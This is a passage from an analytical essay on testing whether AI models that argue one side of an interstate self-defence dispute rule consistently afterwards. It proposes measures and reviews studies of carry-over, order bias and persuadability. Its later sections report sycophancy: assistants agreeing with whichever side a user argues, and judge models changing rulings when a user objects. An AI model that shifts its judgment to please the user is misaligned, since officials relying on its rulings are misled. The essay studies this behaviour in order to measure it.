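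The researchers had dropped every question on which any model changed its view when the wording changed, which left 145 of the 300. The link between neutral views and advocacy therefore comes from questions on which the models had stable views, and contested questions about armed force may be more like the dropped ones.

Lawyers will object that a tribunal need not accept what a party concedes about the law. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said it does not rely only on the parties' arguments to establish the law. Both states agreed about the customary ban on force, but the judges still looked for evidence of the rule in what states do and what they believe the law requires. If A's advocate concedes that A had to ask B first, a tribunal may properly hold that no such duty exists.

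That answer is incomplete because the test asks whether one model, given the same legal texts twice, read them in two different ways. It doesn't ask whether the tribunal respected a concession, and a tribunal in a fresh context has never seen the brief. A difference between the two readings is still suspicious, but less so on a point of law than on a point of fact. An advocate may concede a doubtful legal rule to keep the judges' attention on a better argument, but it has little reason to concede that A never contacted B if the file shows that A did.

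If the model's ruling doesn't draw on the assessment behind its brief, the test has found the instability it was designed to detect. If one of the other two premises fails, because of an oversight or a clever tactic, the resulting mismatch would only look like instability. Even a perfect advocate and a perfect tribunal could produce a mismatch, so the rule that the brief and ruling should agree allows exceptions.

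### Three measures

The three measures below were created for this test. Nobody appears to have used them on real briefs and rulings, so their usual values are unknown.

#### Contradiction rate

The contradiction rate covers points that the advocate conceded outright. Let c be the number of these points that the tribunal then decided, and let u be the number it decided in the conceding side's favour without explanation.

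contradiction rate = u / c

The tribunal hasn't seen the brief, so it can't explain why it departs from a concession. "Without explanation" therefore means that the tribunal gives no reason, from the file or the legal texts, for its own finding on the point. For example, the point counts if the advocate concedes that A should have asked B to act and the tribunal states only that A "had exhausted peaceful means". It would not count if the tribunal added that B's government had publicly refused all cooperation, and the file supported this.

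Concessions made for the sake of argument don't count either, because the advocate never accepted the weakness. Most briefs contain few outright concessions, so a rate of 50% may mean one point out of two. The tester should therefore report the counts along with the rate, and should list points of fact and law separately.

#### Blind-spot rate

Let d be the number of decisive points, and b the number that neither the brief for A nor the brief for B raised.

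blind-spot rate = b / d

A point counts as raised unless it is coded "omitted" in the brief. Suppose both briefs argue about whether the militia's raids were serious enough to be an armed attack, and the model then rules against A because A never asked B to act. A's advocate had a good reason not to mention this, but B's advocate had every reason to, since it would have won the case. Tactics therefore explain very little of the blind-spot rate, so it is the measure closest to a plain count of mistakes.

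Blind spots matter most when a user gives a judge model only the two briefs instead of the whole file. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* notes that an advocate's new point may improve the decision by letting the judge consider something it might otherwise have missed. A judge that sees only the briefs gets no such help with a point both briefs omit. The rate also understates the problem because it can't include decisive points missing from the issue list.

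#### Lift

The lift measures whether the model conceded or avoided decisive weaknesses more often than other weaknesses:

lift = (share of decisive weaknesses conceded or avoided) − (share of non-decisive weaknesses conceded or avoided)

The lift has the same form as Cho and colleagues' favourability score. Subtracting one share from the other also deals with the problem Li and colleagues had with a model that approves everything. An advocate that concedes every weakness has a share of 100% in both groups, so its lift is zero.

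The lift can be calculated only for the losing side's brief. If the model rules against A, reversing one of A's weaknesses may change the result, which would make that weakness decisive. Reversing one of B's weaknesses would only help B, which has already won. Even for the loser, the lift can't be calculated if all of its weaknesses are decisive or none are.

Both kinds of concession count, as does avoidance, but contesting, bare mention and oversight don't. If the tester can't tell whether some omissions are avoidances or oversights, they can calculate the lift twice, first treating those omissions as avoidances and then as oversights.

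The lift is the sum of two parts, and the tester should report both as well as the total:

concession lift = (share of decisive weaknesses conceded) − (share of non-decisive weaknesses conceded)

avoidance lift = (share of decisive weaknesses avoided) − (share of non-decisive weaknesses avoided)

Avoidance lift and concession lift can have opposite signs. If the model avoids every decisive weakness and concedes all the others, its avoidance lift is 100 percentage points, its concession lift is −100, and the total is zero. The total alone would make the brief look unrelated to the ruling, even though the model perfectly separated the decisive weaknesses from the others.

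| Result | Concession lift | Avoidance lift |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The model mostly gave up points that later decided its ruling | The model mostly left out points that later decided its ruling |
| Near zero | Its concessions were unrelated to what decided the ruling | Its avoidances were unrelated to what decided the ruling |
| Negative | It mostly conceded points that didn't matter | It mostly left out points that didn't matter |

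If the original argument is right, the total should be positive. A positive total doesn't show that the ruling is right, or even that the model is generally reliable. Among Mancoridis and Hitzig's ten models, the more self-consistent ones also reproduced more medical mistakes from a set that physicians had confirmed. Within a single model, though, greater consistency on a medical concept didn't predict more mistakes on it.

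A total may be negative because the model contested the decisive weaknesses, as a good advocate would, or because it overlooked them. The tester can tell which by comparing the share of decisive weaknesses the model contested with the share it overlooked. A model that contests nearly all of them has a negative lift but no obvious fault.

#### How large a lift could be chance

With only a few weaknesses in each case, a model could produce a large lift by luck. The tester can estimate how often by shuffling the labels:

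1. Calculate the lift for each case and take the average.
2. Within each case, assign the labels "decisive" and "non-decisive" to the weaknesses at random, keeping the number of each label the same.
3. Calculate the average lift again, and repeat the shuffling 10,000 times.
4. Count how often a shuffled average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

If that happens in 3% of the shuffles, chance alone would rarely produce a lift that large. The tester should repeat the shuffles for the concession lift and the avoidance lift.

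The tester must shuffle the labels only within each case. In a weak case, there may be many decisive weaknesses and the model may concede a great deal, while in a strong case there are few and it concedes little. Shuffling across cases could therefore make a link appear even if the model's choices within each case were random. The tester should also merge weaknesses that rest on the same fact into one entry before the model argues or rules. The model will tend to treat such weaknesses alike, so shuffling them separately would make the result look more certain than it is.

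One case is rarely enough to detect a pattern. If A has five weaknesses and one is decisive, the "decisive" label can fall on only five possible weaknesses, so even the largest possible lift would arise by chance at least one time in five. With four decisive weaknesses out of ten, there are 210 possible arrangements, enough to detect a very strong pattern but not a moderate one.

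## Whether arguing a side changes later judgment

The measures above compare a brief with a ruling that the model wrote in a fresh context. If an official asks for both in the same conversation, the model may rule for State A just because it has argued for A.

A tester can measure this carry-over without knowing the correct ruling. The model argues for A in half of the conversations and for B in the other half, then rules on the same file each time:

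carry-over = share of rulings for A after arguing for A − share of rulings for A after arguing for B

If the model rules for A in 14 of 20 conversations after arguing for A, and in 9 of 20 after arguing for B, carry-over is 70% − 45%, or 25 percentage points. A negative figure means the model tends to rule against the side it argued.

### People who have argued a side

Arguing a side can change people's later judgment within an hour. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise at two American law schools. Over six semesters, 391 students took part in a mock appeal to the US Supreme Court in *United States v. Newman*, an insider trading case. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one acted as a judge. Roles were assigned effectively at random. In five of the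 six semesters, students learned their role in class, read a short file for 15 to 30 minutes and argued for ten minutes. They then predicted anonymously which side would win.

Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. That is a carry-over of 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11. Of the student judges, 40% predicted that the government would win.

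Spamann's comparison works like a consistency check. Nobody knows the true chance that the government would have won, but if two randomly formed groups give systematically different estimates of it, at least one must be wrong.

Spamann notes that 70% of the students could have been unbiased even though the average lean was 30 points. A model could likewise switch sides in a few disputes and never in the rest, so a tester should report carry-over for each dispute as well as the average.

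In the last two semesters, half of the students saw a reminder, before making their prediction, that they had been advocates and that the question now called for the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among those who got their roles in class and didn't see it. The margin of error for the reminded group was also 26 points, so the reminder could have had a substantial benefit, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

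Arguing a side shifts practising lawyers' beliefs too, and paying people to be accurate doesn't remove the effect. In an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner (2013), which Spamann reviews, lay people acted as interns for the prosecutor or the defence and sketched the pleadings in a criminal case. Their bias persisted after they gave up the role and no longer had a motive to favour either side.

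This suggests that wishful thinking isn't the whole explanation. Spamann considers the result more consistent with coherence-based reasoning, in which people adjust their view of separate pieces of evidence until the pieces fit together. Someone who has argued that State B controlled a militia might also come to see the militia's raids as more serious, although control and seriousness are separate questions.

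Some remedies have worked better than a reminder. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff (1997) asked people assigned to one side of a dispute to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. According to Spamann, this eliminated both the bias and the failures to settle that came with it. Mark Schweizer also eliminated the bias in a 2018 experiment, by having participants estimate several probabilities separately and then showing them what the estimates implied together. Neither experiment involved lawyers or questions of law.

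Given the result on listing weaknesses, the tester should keep the existing request for weaknesses in A's case in a separate conversation. If the model listed them between the brief and the ruling, that might reduce the carry-over the tester is trying to measure. A ministry that wants a good forecast would want to reduce the carry-over, so it could ask for the weaknesses first, though a remedy that works on people may not work on a model.

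### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifts in the same way. The study used induced compliance, a procedure in which psychologists get people to write in favour of something they oppose and then ask for their own opinion. GPT-4o wrote essays of about 600 words arguing that Vladimir Putin was a good leader or a bad one. In the same conversation, it then rated his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision, each from 1 to 7. In the control conversations, it wrote about the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve used in statistics, before rating him.

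Before the ratings, the researchers told the model it was moving on to an unrelated task. They asked it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin. They also put each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that one rating couldn't influence another.

The first study had 150 conversations, and the ratings moved toward the position the essay argued. The second had 900 and also varied whether the model appeared to have a choice. In the choice version, the researchers told the model it was free to choose which essay to write, but that they already had some of one kind and needed more of the other. In the no-choice version, they told it it must write a particular essay and added "I insist".

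The table shows the average ratings in the second study. Zero is the average over all conversations, and the unit is one standard deviation.

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports the shift in rating points. After choosing to write a favourable essay about Putin, GPT-4o rated his leadership 1.5 points higher than after choosing to write an unfavourable one, and rated his effect on Russia two points higher. The researchers confirmed the result with essays about Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt.

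Lehr and colleagues describe these effects as enormous compared with those in people. They use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores:

d = (average 1 − average 2) / standard deviation

Between essays for and against Putin, d was 3.23 without a choice and 4.18 with one. These figures are hard to compare with human ones because the spread of ratings in an experiment on people includes differences of opinion between them, while here it includes only one model's variation from one conversation to the next. If the model usually gives similar ratings, even a moderate shift will produce a very large d. The shift in points is easier to interpret, and Lehr considers that shift unusually large for a 600-word essay too.

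A model told to argue for State A doesn't choose its side, so the no-choice results are the ones relevant to the test. Without a choice, about three quarters of the gap remained (1.76 out of 2.32). The shift occurred even though the model was asked to ignore the essay. Every conversation included that request, so the experiment can't show whether the request reduced the shift.

A moderate shift in judgment can show up in a rating, but it would change a ruling for or against A mainly in disputes that were already close. A tester who uses only one-sided disputes may therefore find no carry-over in a model that would show plenty in close ones. A clear precedent might also limit the effect, since GPT-4o followed precedent closely in Posner and Saran's experiment.

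#### Whether the choice matters

Lehr and colleagues accept that the shift without a choice may be what they call a context window effect, in which a favourable essay earlier in the conversation makes favourable text more likely later on. They argue that such an effect shouldn't depend on whether the model chose its side. The shift was larger when the model had a choice, which suggests to them that GPT-4o imitates the human drive to keep opinions and actions consistent. They don't claim that the model is conscious.

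The researchers also considered whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice, and so gave itself better arguments. Claude 3.5 rated the quality and tone of all 600 essays about Putin. Controlling for those ratings hardly changed the effect of choice.

Their interpretation is still open to doubt because the two versions of the instructions differ in more than whether they offer a choice. One explains what the researchers need and mentions both kinds of essay, while the other uses "must" and "I insist". This difference in wording could have affected the later ratings even if the model did not represent itself as having chosen anything.

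The human result that GPT-4o supposedly imitates is also in doubt. Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a new version of a 1983 experiment, with nearly 4,900 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most of the laboratories, students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees at their own university, which most students opposed. Researchers let some students choose whether to write the essay and told others to write it. Students who argued for higher fees ended up favouring them more than students who wrote about a neutral topic, but having a choice made no difference.

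In this respect, GPT-4o behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like the people in the replication. It may have learned the textbook result from its training data and reproduced it in a familiar set-up. Even if that guess is wrong, treating sensitivity to choice as a sign of human-like self-persuasion is a problem.

Cummins and colleagues made a more direct objection in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They report that a favourable or unfavourable essay affects GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it. If so, the content of the conversation is enough to explain the shift. They add that seemingly irrelevant features of an instruction can drastically change a model's answers.

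Lehr and colleagues replied in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that new data invalidate this evidence, and repeated that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics a human pattern. The two sides still dispute whether GPT-4o's authorship of an essay affects its ratings, but they agree that the essay's content can. Even if authorship has no effect, this is a problem for an official who asks a model for a forecast when a brief is already in the conversation.

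### Debates between models

In a debate, a model reads arguments against its side as well as writing arguments for it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded models' answers to moral dilemmas and to requests that raised safety concerns. They then paired models that disagreed, had them discuss the question for up to ten rounds, and asked the question again. They measured the change using a choice between two statements, a rating from 0 to 100, and what the model would do in a practical situation, such as deciding as a city official whether to allow a performance without the right permits.

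| Model | Changed its stated answer | Changed its action | Average move away from its first view, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 29.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 19.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 18.0 |

These changes appear to run in the opposite direction from those Lehr and colleagues found. Each model was told that the other held an opposing view and was invited to argue that its own view was correct, so a model that changed its answer was moving away from the side it had just defended.

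The opponent's arguments are the most likely reason. In another version of the experiment, where one model tried to persuade the other, GPT-5 changed its stated answer in 72.7% of cases when the persuader relied on facts and data. But neither version isolates the effect of the model's own advocacy. That would require a model to argue its side and then answer again without reading an opponent's arguments.

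The percentages also need care because they count every change of answer, including any that would have occurred if the researchers had asked the same question twice. Half of the questions in the debates were safety requests that one model had agreed to answer and the other had refused. Geng and colleagues observe that Claude often refused such requests and could persuade the other model that they were harmful. A model that becomes more cautious about a risky request might not change its mind about who controlled a militia.

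Claude's stated answers also look much steadier than GPT-5's, but the two models hardly differ in their actions. A ruling is an official decision, so it may be closer to an action than to a stated answer.

Models also changed their answers when they only read texts and had no opponent. They summarised political texts of up to 80,000 words and then answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control and immigration. GPT-5 changed its stated answer in 13.5% of cases and Grok 4 in 27.2%, and stated views generally moved towards the politics of the text. The researchers blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question, up to 200 of them, but this didn't consistently reduce the shift. The general slant of a long text may therefore be enough to affect an answer. If the same is true of legal briefs, a brief about attribution could also change a model's finding on necessity.

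Prasad and Nguyen's debates, described earlier, seem to show the opposite, because models reported more confidence as they read their opponents' speeches. When models debated copies of themselves and were told only that their opponent was equally capable, the chance they gave themselves of winning rose on average from 64.1% to 75.2%. The rise was smaller when they were also told that the chance was exactly 50%, and most of it came between the first speech and the second.

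The amount of text on each side doesn't readily explain this rise in confidence. A debater had seen only its own argument after its opening speech, two of its own speeches and one of its opponent's after its second, and three of its own and two of its opponent's after its last. Its own side's share of the speeches fell from 100% to 60%, so a model that simply leaned towards whichever side took up more of the conversation should have become less confident.

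A model can expect to win a debate with a case that it would reject as a judge. The two results are compatible because Prasad and Nguyen asked about the chance of winning, whereas Geng and colleagues asked which statement the model agreed with. Neither result shows how a model would rule after writing a brief alone.

### The same argument from two points of view

A role can change a model's judgment even when the arguments stay the same. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users explain an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark replies that changed their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not.

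Eight models judged every reply from two points of view. In the first-person version, the model played the poster and said whether the reply had changed "its own" view. In the observer version, it predicted whether the reply would have changed the poster's view.

All eight models were more resistant to persuasion as observers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it reported a change of mind that hadn't happened in 37.6% of its judgments and missed one that had in 8.0%. As an observer, it made these errors in 8.6% and 38.2% of its judgments, respectively. In the first-person version, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in 2026, agreed with the real posters more than any other model did, but its kappa was only 0.178, where 0 is chance.

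Playing someone with an opinion made models quicker to give up that opinion, so models do not always defend the role they are given. Chen and colleagues attribute this to models' habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking to them. The forum may also have contributed. People who post there invite others to change their views, so a good imitation of a poster would be open to persuasion.

The experiment doesn't test advocacy, because other people wrote all the arguments. Its two questions also differ in more than the role, since one calls for a reaction and the other for a prediction about a stranger. The experiment still gives a reason not to apply the Putin results directly to rulings. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its own perceptions, whereas a tribunal considers a dispute from outside. If the observer result also holds in law, a model told to act as a tribunal may be swayed less by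 a brief than GPT-4o was by its essay.

### Three explanations of carry-over

The simplest explanation is the wording of the brief. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next from everything in the conversation so far. A brief for A adds many sentences that favour A, which can make a ruling for A more likely. If this explanation is right, an identical brief by another lawyer would have the same effect.

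A brief can also influence the ruling through what it leaves out. The attorney summaries of Swiss judgments, for example, omitted facts. A model that relies on its own brief instead of rereading the file would rule without whatever the brief omitted.

Another explanation is that the model is still partly following the instruction to argue for A, which remains in the conversation after the request for a neutral ruling. This could happen even if the model had not yet written a brief.

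The third explanation is something like human self-persuasion. If it is right, arguing A's case changes how the model assesses the evidence more than reading the same brief from someone else would.

An ordinary chat doesn't retrain the model, so even self-persuasion can affect later judgment only through the text of the conversation. The explanations differ over which part of that text matters: the words of the brief, the instruction to argue, or the record showing that the model wrote the brief. None of them predicts carry-over once all that text is gone. A tester therefore has to look for carry-over within one conversation, and compare concessions with rulings across separate ones. Some chat products also remember earlier conversations. Lehr and colleagues switched that feature off, and a lawyer who leaves it on may not get a fresh context by opening a new chat.

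The evidence so far best supports the wording of the text as the cause of the shifts in judgment. GPT-4o's ratings shifted even when it had no choice of essay, and Geng and colleagues' models shifted after reading texts they hadn't written. A lingering instruction is a less likely explanation of the Putin results, because the researchers had told the model that the ratings were an unrelated task. Role seems to matter in the debates and on ChangeMyView, but it made the debaters more confident in their own side and the models playing posters less attached to theirs. The main evidence for self-persuasion is the effect of choice, which the different instructions might explain.

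### How to tell the explanations apart

A tester can separate the explanations by keeping the brief's wording fixed and changing its context. The model first writes a brief for A, which the tester saves. The tester then builds five versions of the conversation, each ending with the same file and request for a neutral ruling. Chat systems label each message as the user's or the model's, and a tester with access to the programming interface can usually place the saved brief under either label.

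| What comes before the request to rule | A's brief is present | Instruction to argue for A | Model appears as author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| An instruction to argue for A, with no brief written | No | Yes | No |
| The brief, presented as another lawyer's | Yes | No | No |
| The brief, presented as the model's own, after a request that named no side | Yes | No | Yes |
| An instruction to argue for A, then the brief as the model's own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

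Suppose the model rules for A in 8 of 20 runs with nothing before the request, and in 8 of 20 after the instruction alone. It rules for A in 13 runs after another lawyer's brief, 13 after the same brief under its own name, and 14 in the full version. The brief raises the share of rulings for A from 40% to 65% whoever appears to have written it, which supports the wording explanation. The one extra ruling for A in the full version could easily be chance.

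If the figure had stayed at 8 with another lawyer's brief but risen to 14 with the model's own, authorship would be the better explanation. If the instruction alone had raised it to 14, the model would probably still be acting as an advocate. The causes can also combine. An instruction might matter only when there is a brief to defend, and the figure would then rise only in the full version. The tester should repeat the versions with a brief for B, because a model may be easier to move towards one state than the other.

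The reasons in the ruling can also help distinguish continued advocacy from self-persuasion. A model that is still acting as an advocate will tend to omit the same weaknesses as the brief and dismiss B's arguments without weighing them. Self-persuasion might appear as a changed finding on a point the brief didn't cover. For example, after arguing only that B controlled the militia, the model might also find the raids more serious. Geng and colleagues' reading experiment suggests that reading a slanted text could have the same effect, so the tester would need to check whether another lawyer's brief produces the same change.

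A simpler check is to tell the model that its work for A is over and that it now has no client. If the carry-over disappears, the earlier instruction probably caused it. If the carry-over remains, the official should ask for the ruling in a new conversation, whichever of the other two explanations is right.

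## Separating carry-over from ordinary instability

Suppose a model rules for State A after arguing A's case, and in another conversation rules for State B after arguing B's. Carry-over could explain both rulings, but so could four other things. The model may give different answers when it gets the same file more than once. It may favour whichever state the file names first, and the tester may have named the model's client first both times. It may lean towards A because the conversation contains several pages in A's favour, whoever wrote them. Or it may rule for A because it infers that a user who asks for A's case wants A to win.

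Chance and the order of the parties can change a ruling even when nobody has written a brief, so a tester has to rule them out before claiming any carry-over. The conversation can also change a ruling, either because it contains one-sided text or because it leads the model to guess what the user wants. An official would want to know about both effects, but the tester still has to separate them because their remedies differ. Rewording the request may stop the model from guessing, but it won't remove a slanted brief from the conversation.

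### How often a ruling changes by chance

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured how much models' answers to hard legal questions vary by chance. The researchers took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. The researchers then asked three models who should win, 20 times per question. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero.

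Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The o1 model, which doesn't allow a lower temperature, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received. Newer models have replaced all four, so these rates describe only older models. A question counted as unstable if even one run in 20 differed, so the rates make many of the rulings seem more erratic than they were.

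Only 24 questions were unstable for all three main models. That is about twice as many as chance would produce, but most of the instability was still particular to one model, so a tester can't rely on a figure measured on another model. A legal expert also read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In a dispute about commercial speech, for example, the models upheld a restriction in some answers as no wider than necessary and rejected it in others as too wide. Necessity in self-defence leaves similar room for either conclusion, so the result of a well-reasoned ruling may still be due to chance.

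The noise floor is how often two runs on an identical file disagree. If the model rules for A in k of n runs, the share of pairs that disagree is

noise floor = 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

With 14 rulings for A in 20 runs, the noise floor is 168/380, or 44%. Even if the briefs had no effect, a tester who compares one ruling after arguing for A with one after arguing for B would see different results 44% of the time. Half of those differences would favour the model's client and look like carry-over, but over many runs the other half, which favour the opponent, would cancel them out.

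### Counting changes beyond chance

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract chance directly. Their models judge which of two answers to a question is better. The researchers sent each original prompt twice, then changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers. They call the difference the excess:

excess = share of verdicts that differ after the change − share that differ after plain repetition

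Suppose chance alters 10 of 100 verdicts and the swapped order alters 20. Chance will reverse about 2 of those 20 changes and alter about 8 of the other 80 verdicts, so about 26 verdicts will differ, an excess of 16 over the 10 that chance alone would alter. In general, if the change alters a share q of verdicts and chance independently alters a share r, the excess is q(1 − 2r). The excess can understate the effect but not overstate it, as long as chance is equally strong in both versions.

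The understatement is small for consistent judges but would be severe in a close legal dispute. With a noise floor of 44%, the excess would be only about an eighth of the real effect. The carry-over formula avoids this by comparing the share of rulings for A after each brief instead of counting the individual rulings that changed.

Lukassen and colleagues also set a margin, calling an excess a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above 5 verdicts in 100. The margin matters most for very consistent judges, for which even a handful of changed verdicts is statistically significant. The study included eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Of 88 combinations of model and test, 81 showed a significant excess, but only 43 cleared the margin.

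The table gives results for the five text-writing judges from 2026. The last three columns show the excess per 100 verdicts.

| Judge | Changed on repetition | Changed when order swapped | Excess, order | Excess, claimed majority | Excess, emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2% | 5% | 3 | 1 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4% | 7% | 3 | 6 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 4% | 1 | 5 | 31 |
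| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% | 15% | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9% | 15% | 6 | 3 | 35 |

Swapping the order appears to change 15% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts, but repetition alone changes 9%. None of the five judges exceeded the margin for order, or for a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer. For two judges from the previous generation, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, swapping the order changed 37 and 21 more verdicts in 100 than repetition did. The intervals for Qwen and Haiku still include order effects of up to 9 or 10 verdicts in 100, because the two models' inconsistency makes a small effect hard to detect.

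Emotional tone strongly affected all five judges. Rewriting an answer in an angry tone, for example, may also have made it less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect. Even so, the wording of a text can affect a current model that hardly responds to order. This is a reason to expect that a brief, which is partisan throughout, will have an effect too.

These judges compared answers to everyday questions and school problems, so the noise floor is probably higher for disputes over armed force. Verdicts on close calls are less stable. Across most of the tests, the decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%.

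### Competing advocates before a model judge

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, uses a setup closer to a courtroom. Its 15 disputes come from split decisions, five each from the US courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for each side. A judge model then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates and placed in random order. The study used 20 judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, and ran 24,000 trials.

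Since each advocate was equally likely to appear on either side, a judge unaffected by the advocates' skill would let each of them win about half the time. For any two advocates,

persuadability = |wins of the first − wins of the second| / (2 × number of trials)

The measure runs from 0, when two advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. If one advocate wins 75% of its trials against another, the score is 0.25. Each judge's average score across all pairs of advocates was between 0.08 and 0.20. In the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

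A low score can mean that a judge relies on its own analysis, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties, 57.8% of its results reversed. A test for carry-over has the same weakness, because a model that rules almost at random will show no carry-over.

#### Swapping the parties

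The order test repeated every trial between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments reversed. The table's third column shows how often a judge gave its usual ruling on a dispute when it received no arguments. The last two columns come from a separate trial with an argument for one side only.

| Judge | Result reversed by swapping order | Usual ruling with no arguments | Changed ruling after opposing argument | Same, with its own ruling shown |
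|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 18.1% | 97% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 11.2% | 92% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 93% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24.1% | 88% | 74% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 21.6% | 89% | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 72% | 82% | 77% |

Suttle and Lillis conclude that for almost every judge, swapping the order of the arguments changed results far more than ordinary instability did. This is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gives its usual ruling 97% of the time, so repeated rulings should differ in at most 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or about 6%, of pairs, well below the 18.1% that changed after the swap. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gives its usual ruling only 92% of the time, so chance alone could reverse up to about 15% of its results, more than the 11.2% that reversed.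 A better control would have sent the same two arguments again in the same order, because adding arguments may make a judge more or less stable.

A judge can reverse many results without favouring either position overall. The study reports a significant lean towards one position in eight set-ups, but its figures support only seven. The eighth, Gemini, chose the first party in 51.3% of trials. Of the seven, DeepSeek's reasoning model and one version of Qwen3-8B leaned towards the first party, while two Mistral models, both Claude Haiku 4.5 set-ups and one version of Qwen3-32B leaned towards the second. A tester therefore can't correct for order by assuming the first party always has the advantage.

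#### Legal content and rhetorical form

If a brief sways a ruling, it may have supplied a legal point that the model would have missed, or it may just be well written. Suttle and Lillis tried to distinguish these explanations by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If content mattered, this should have helped the weaker advocates catch up. Judges were slightly less persuadable in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

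In a more direct trial, an advocate with the summary argued against the same model without it. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only one result was significant on its own. The evidence from the three jurisdictions also points towards content. Judges were usually easier to persuade on US law, which models probably know best, than on Irish law, although the difference was significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons.

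Human judgments give some reason to doubt that the judge models responded only to legal merit. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The judge models also differed in how often they favored the side that made more arguments. Gemini 3 Pro ruled for that side less than half the time, while the Qwen models did so in 55% to 59% of trials.

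Legal content seems to have had some effect, but the study doesn't show how much. A test of carry-over should therefore have the model write a new brief for each run. If each state has only one brief, one of them may happen to contain a better point or suit the judge's taste.

### One side's text and the user's side

The last two columns of the table above show how often judges changed sides after reading a one-sided argument. Each judge first ruled on the facts alone, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. When the argument came in a new conversation that didn't mention the earlier ruling, DeepSeek's reasoning model changed sides in 74% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. None of these judges had argued for either side, so a model like DeepSeek's could show a large carry-over just from having a brief in its context.

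In the other version, the user presented the argument in reply to the judge's own ruling. The earlier ruling might have anchored the judge, and the GPT models did change sides less often. The four Claude set-ups changed sides more often, by 31 to 59 percentage points. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. However, the comparison changes two things at once, adding the model's earlier ruling and turning the argument into a user's objection.

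*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) studied pressure from users more fully. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who talked with each of 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese about 38 topics, including abortion and vaccines. The user supported a claim in one conversation, opposed it in another and was undecided in a third. In one version the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and in the other argued without ever asking. After five turns, another model classified the assistant's final position.

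The researchers counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent. The median rate of sycophancy was 50% of topics when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they argued.

| Assistant | User asks for an opinion | User argues a side |
|---|---|---|
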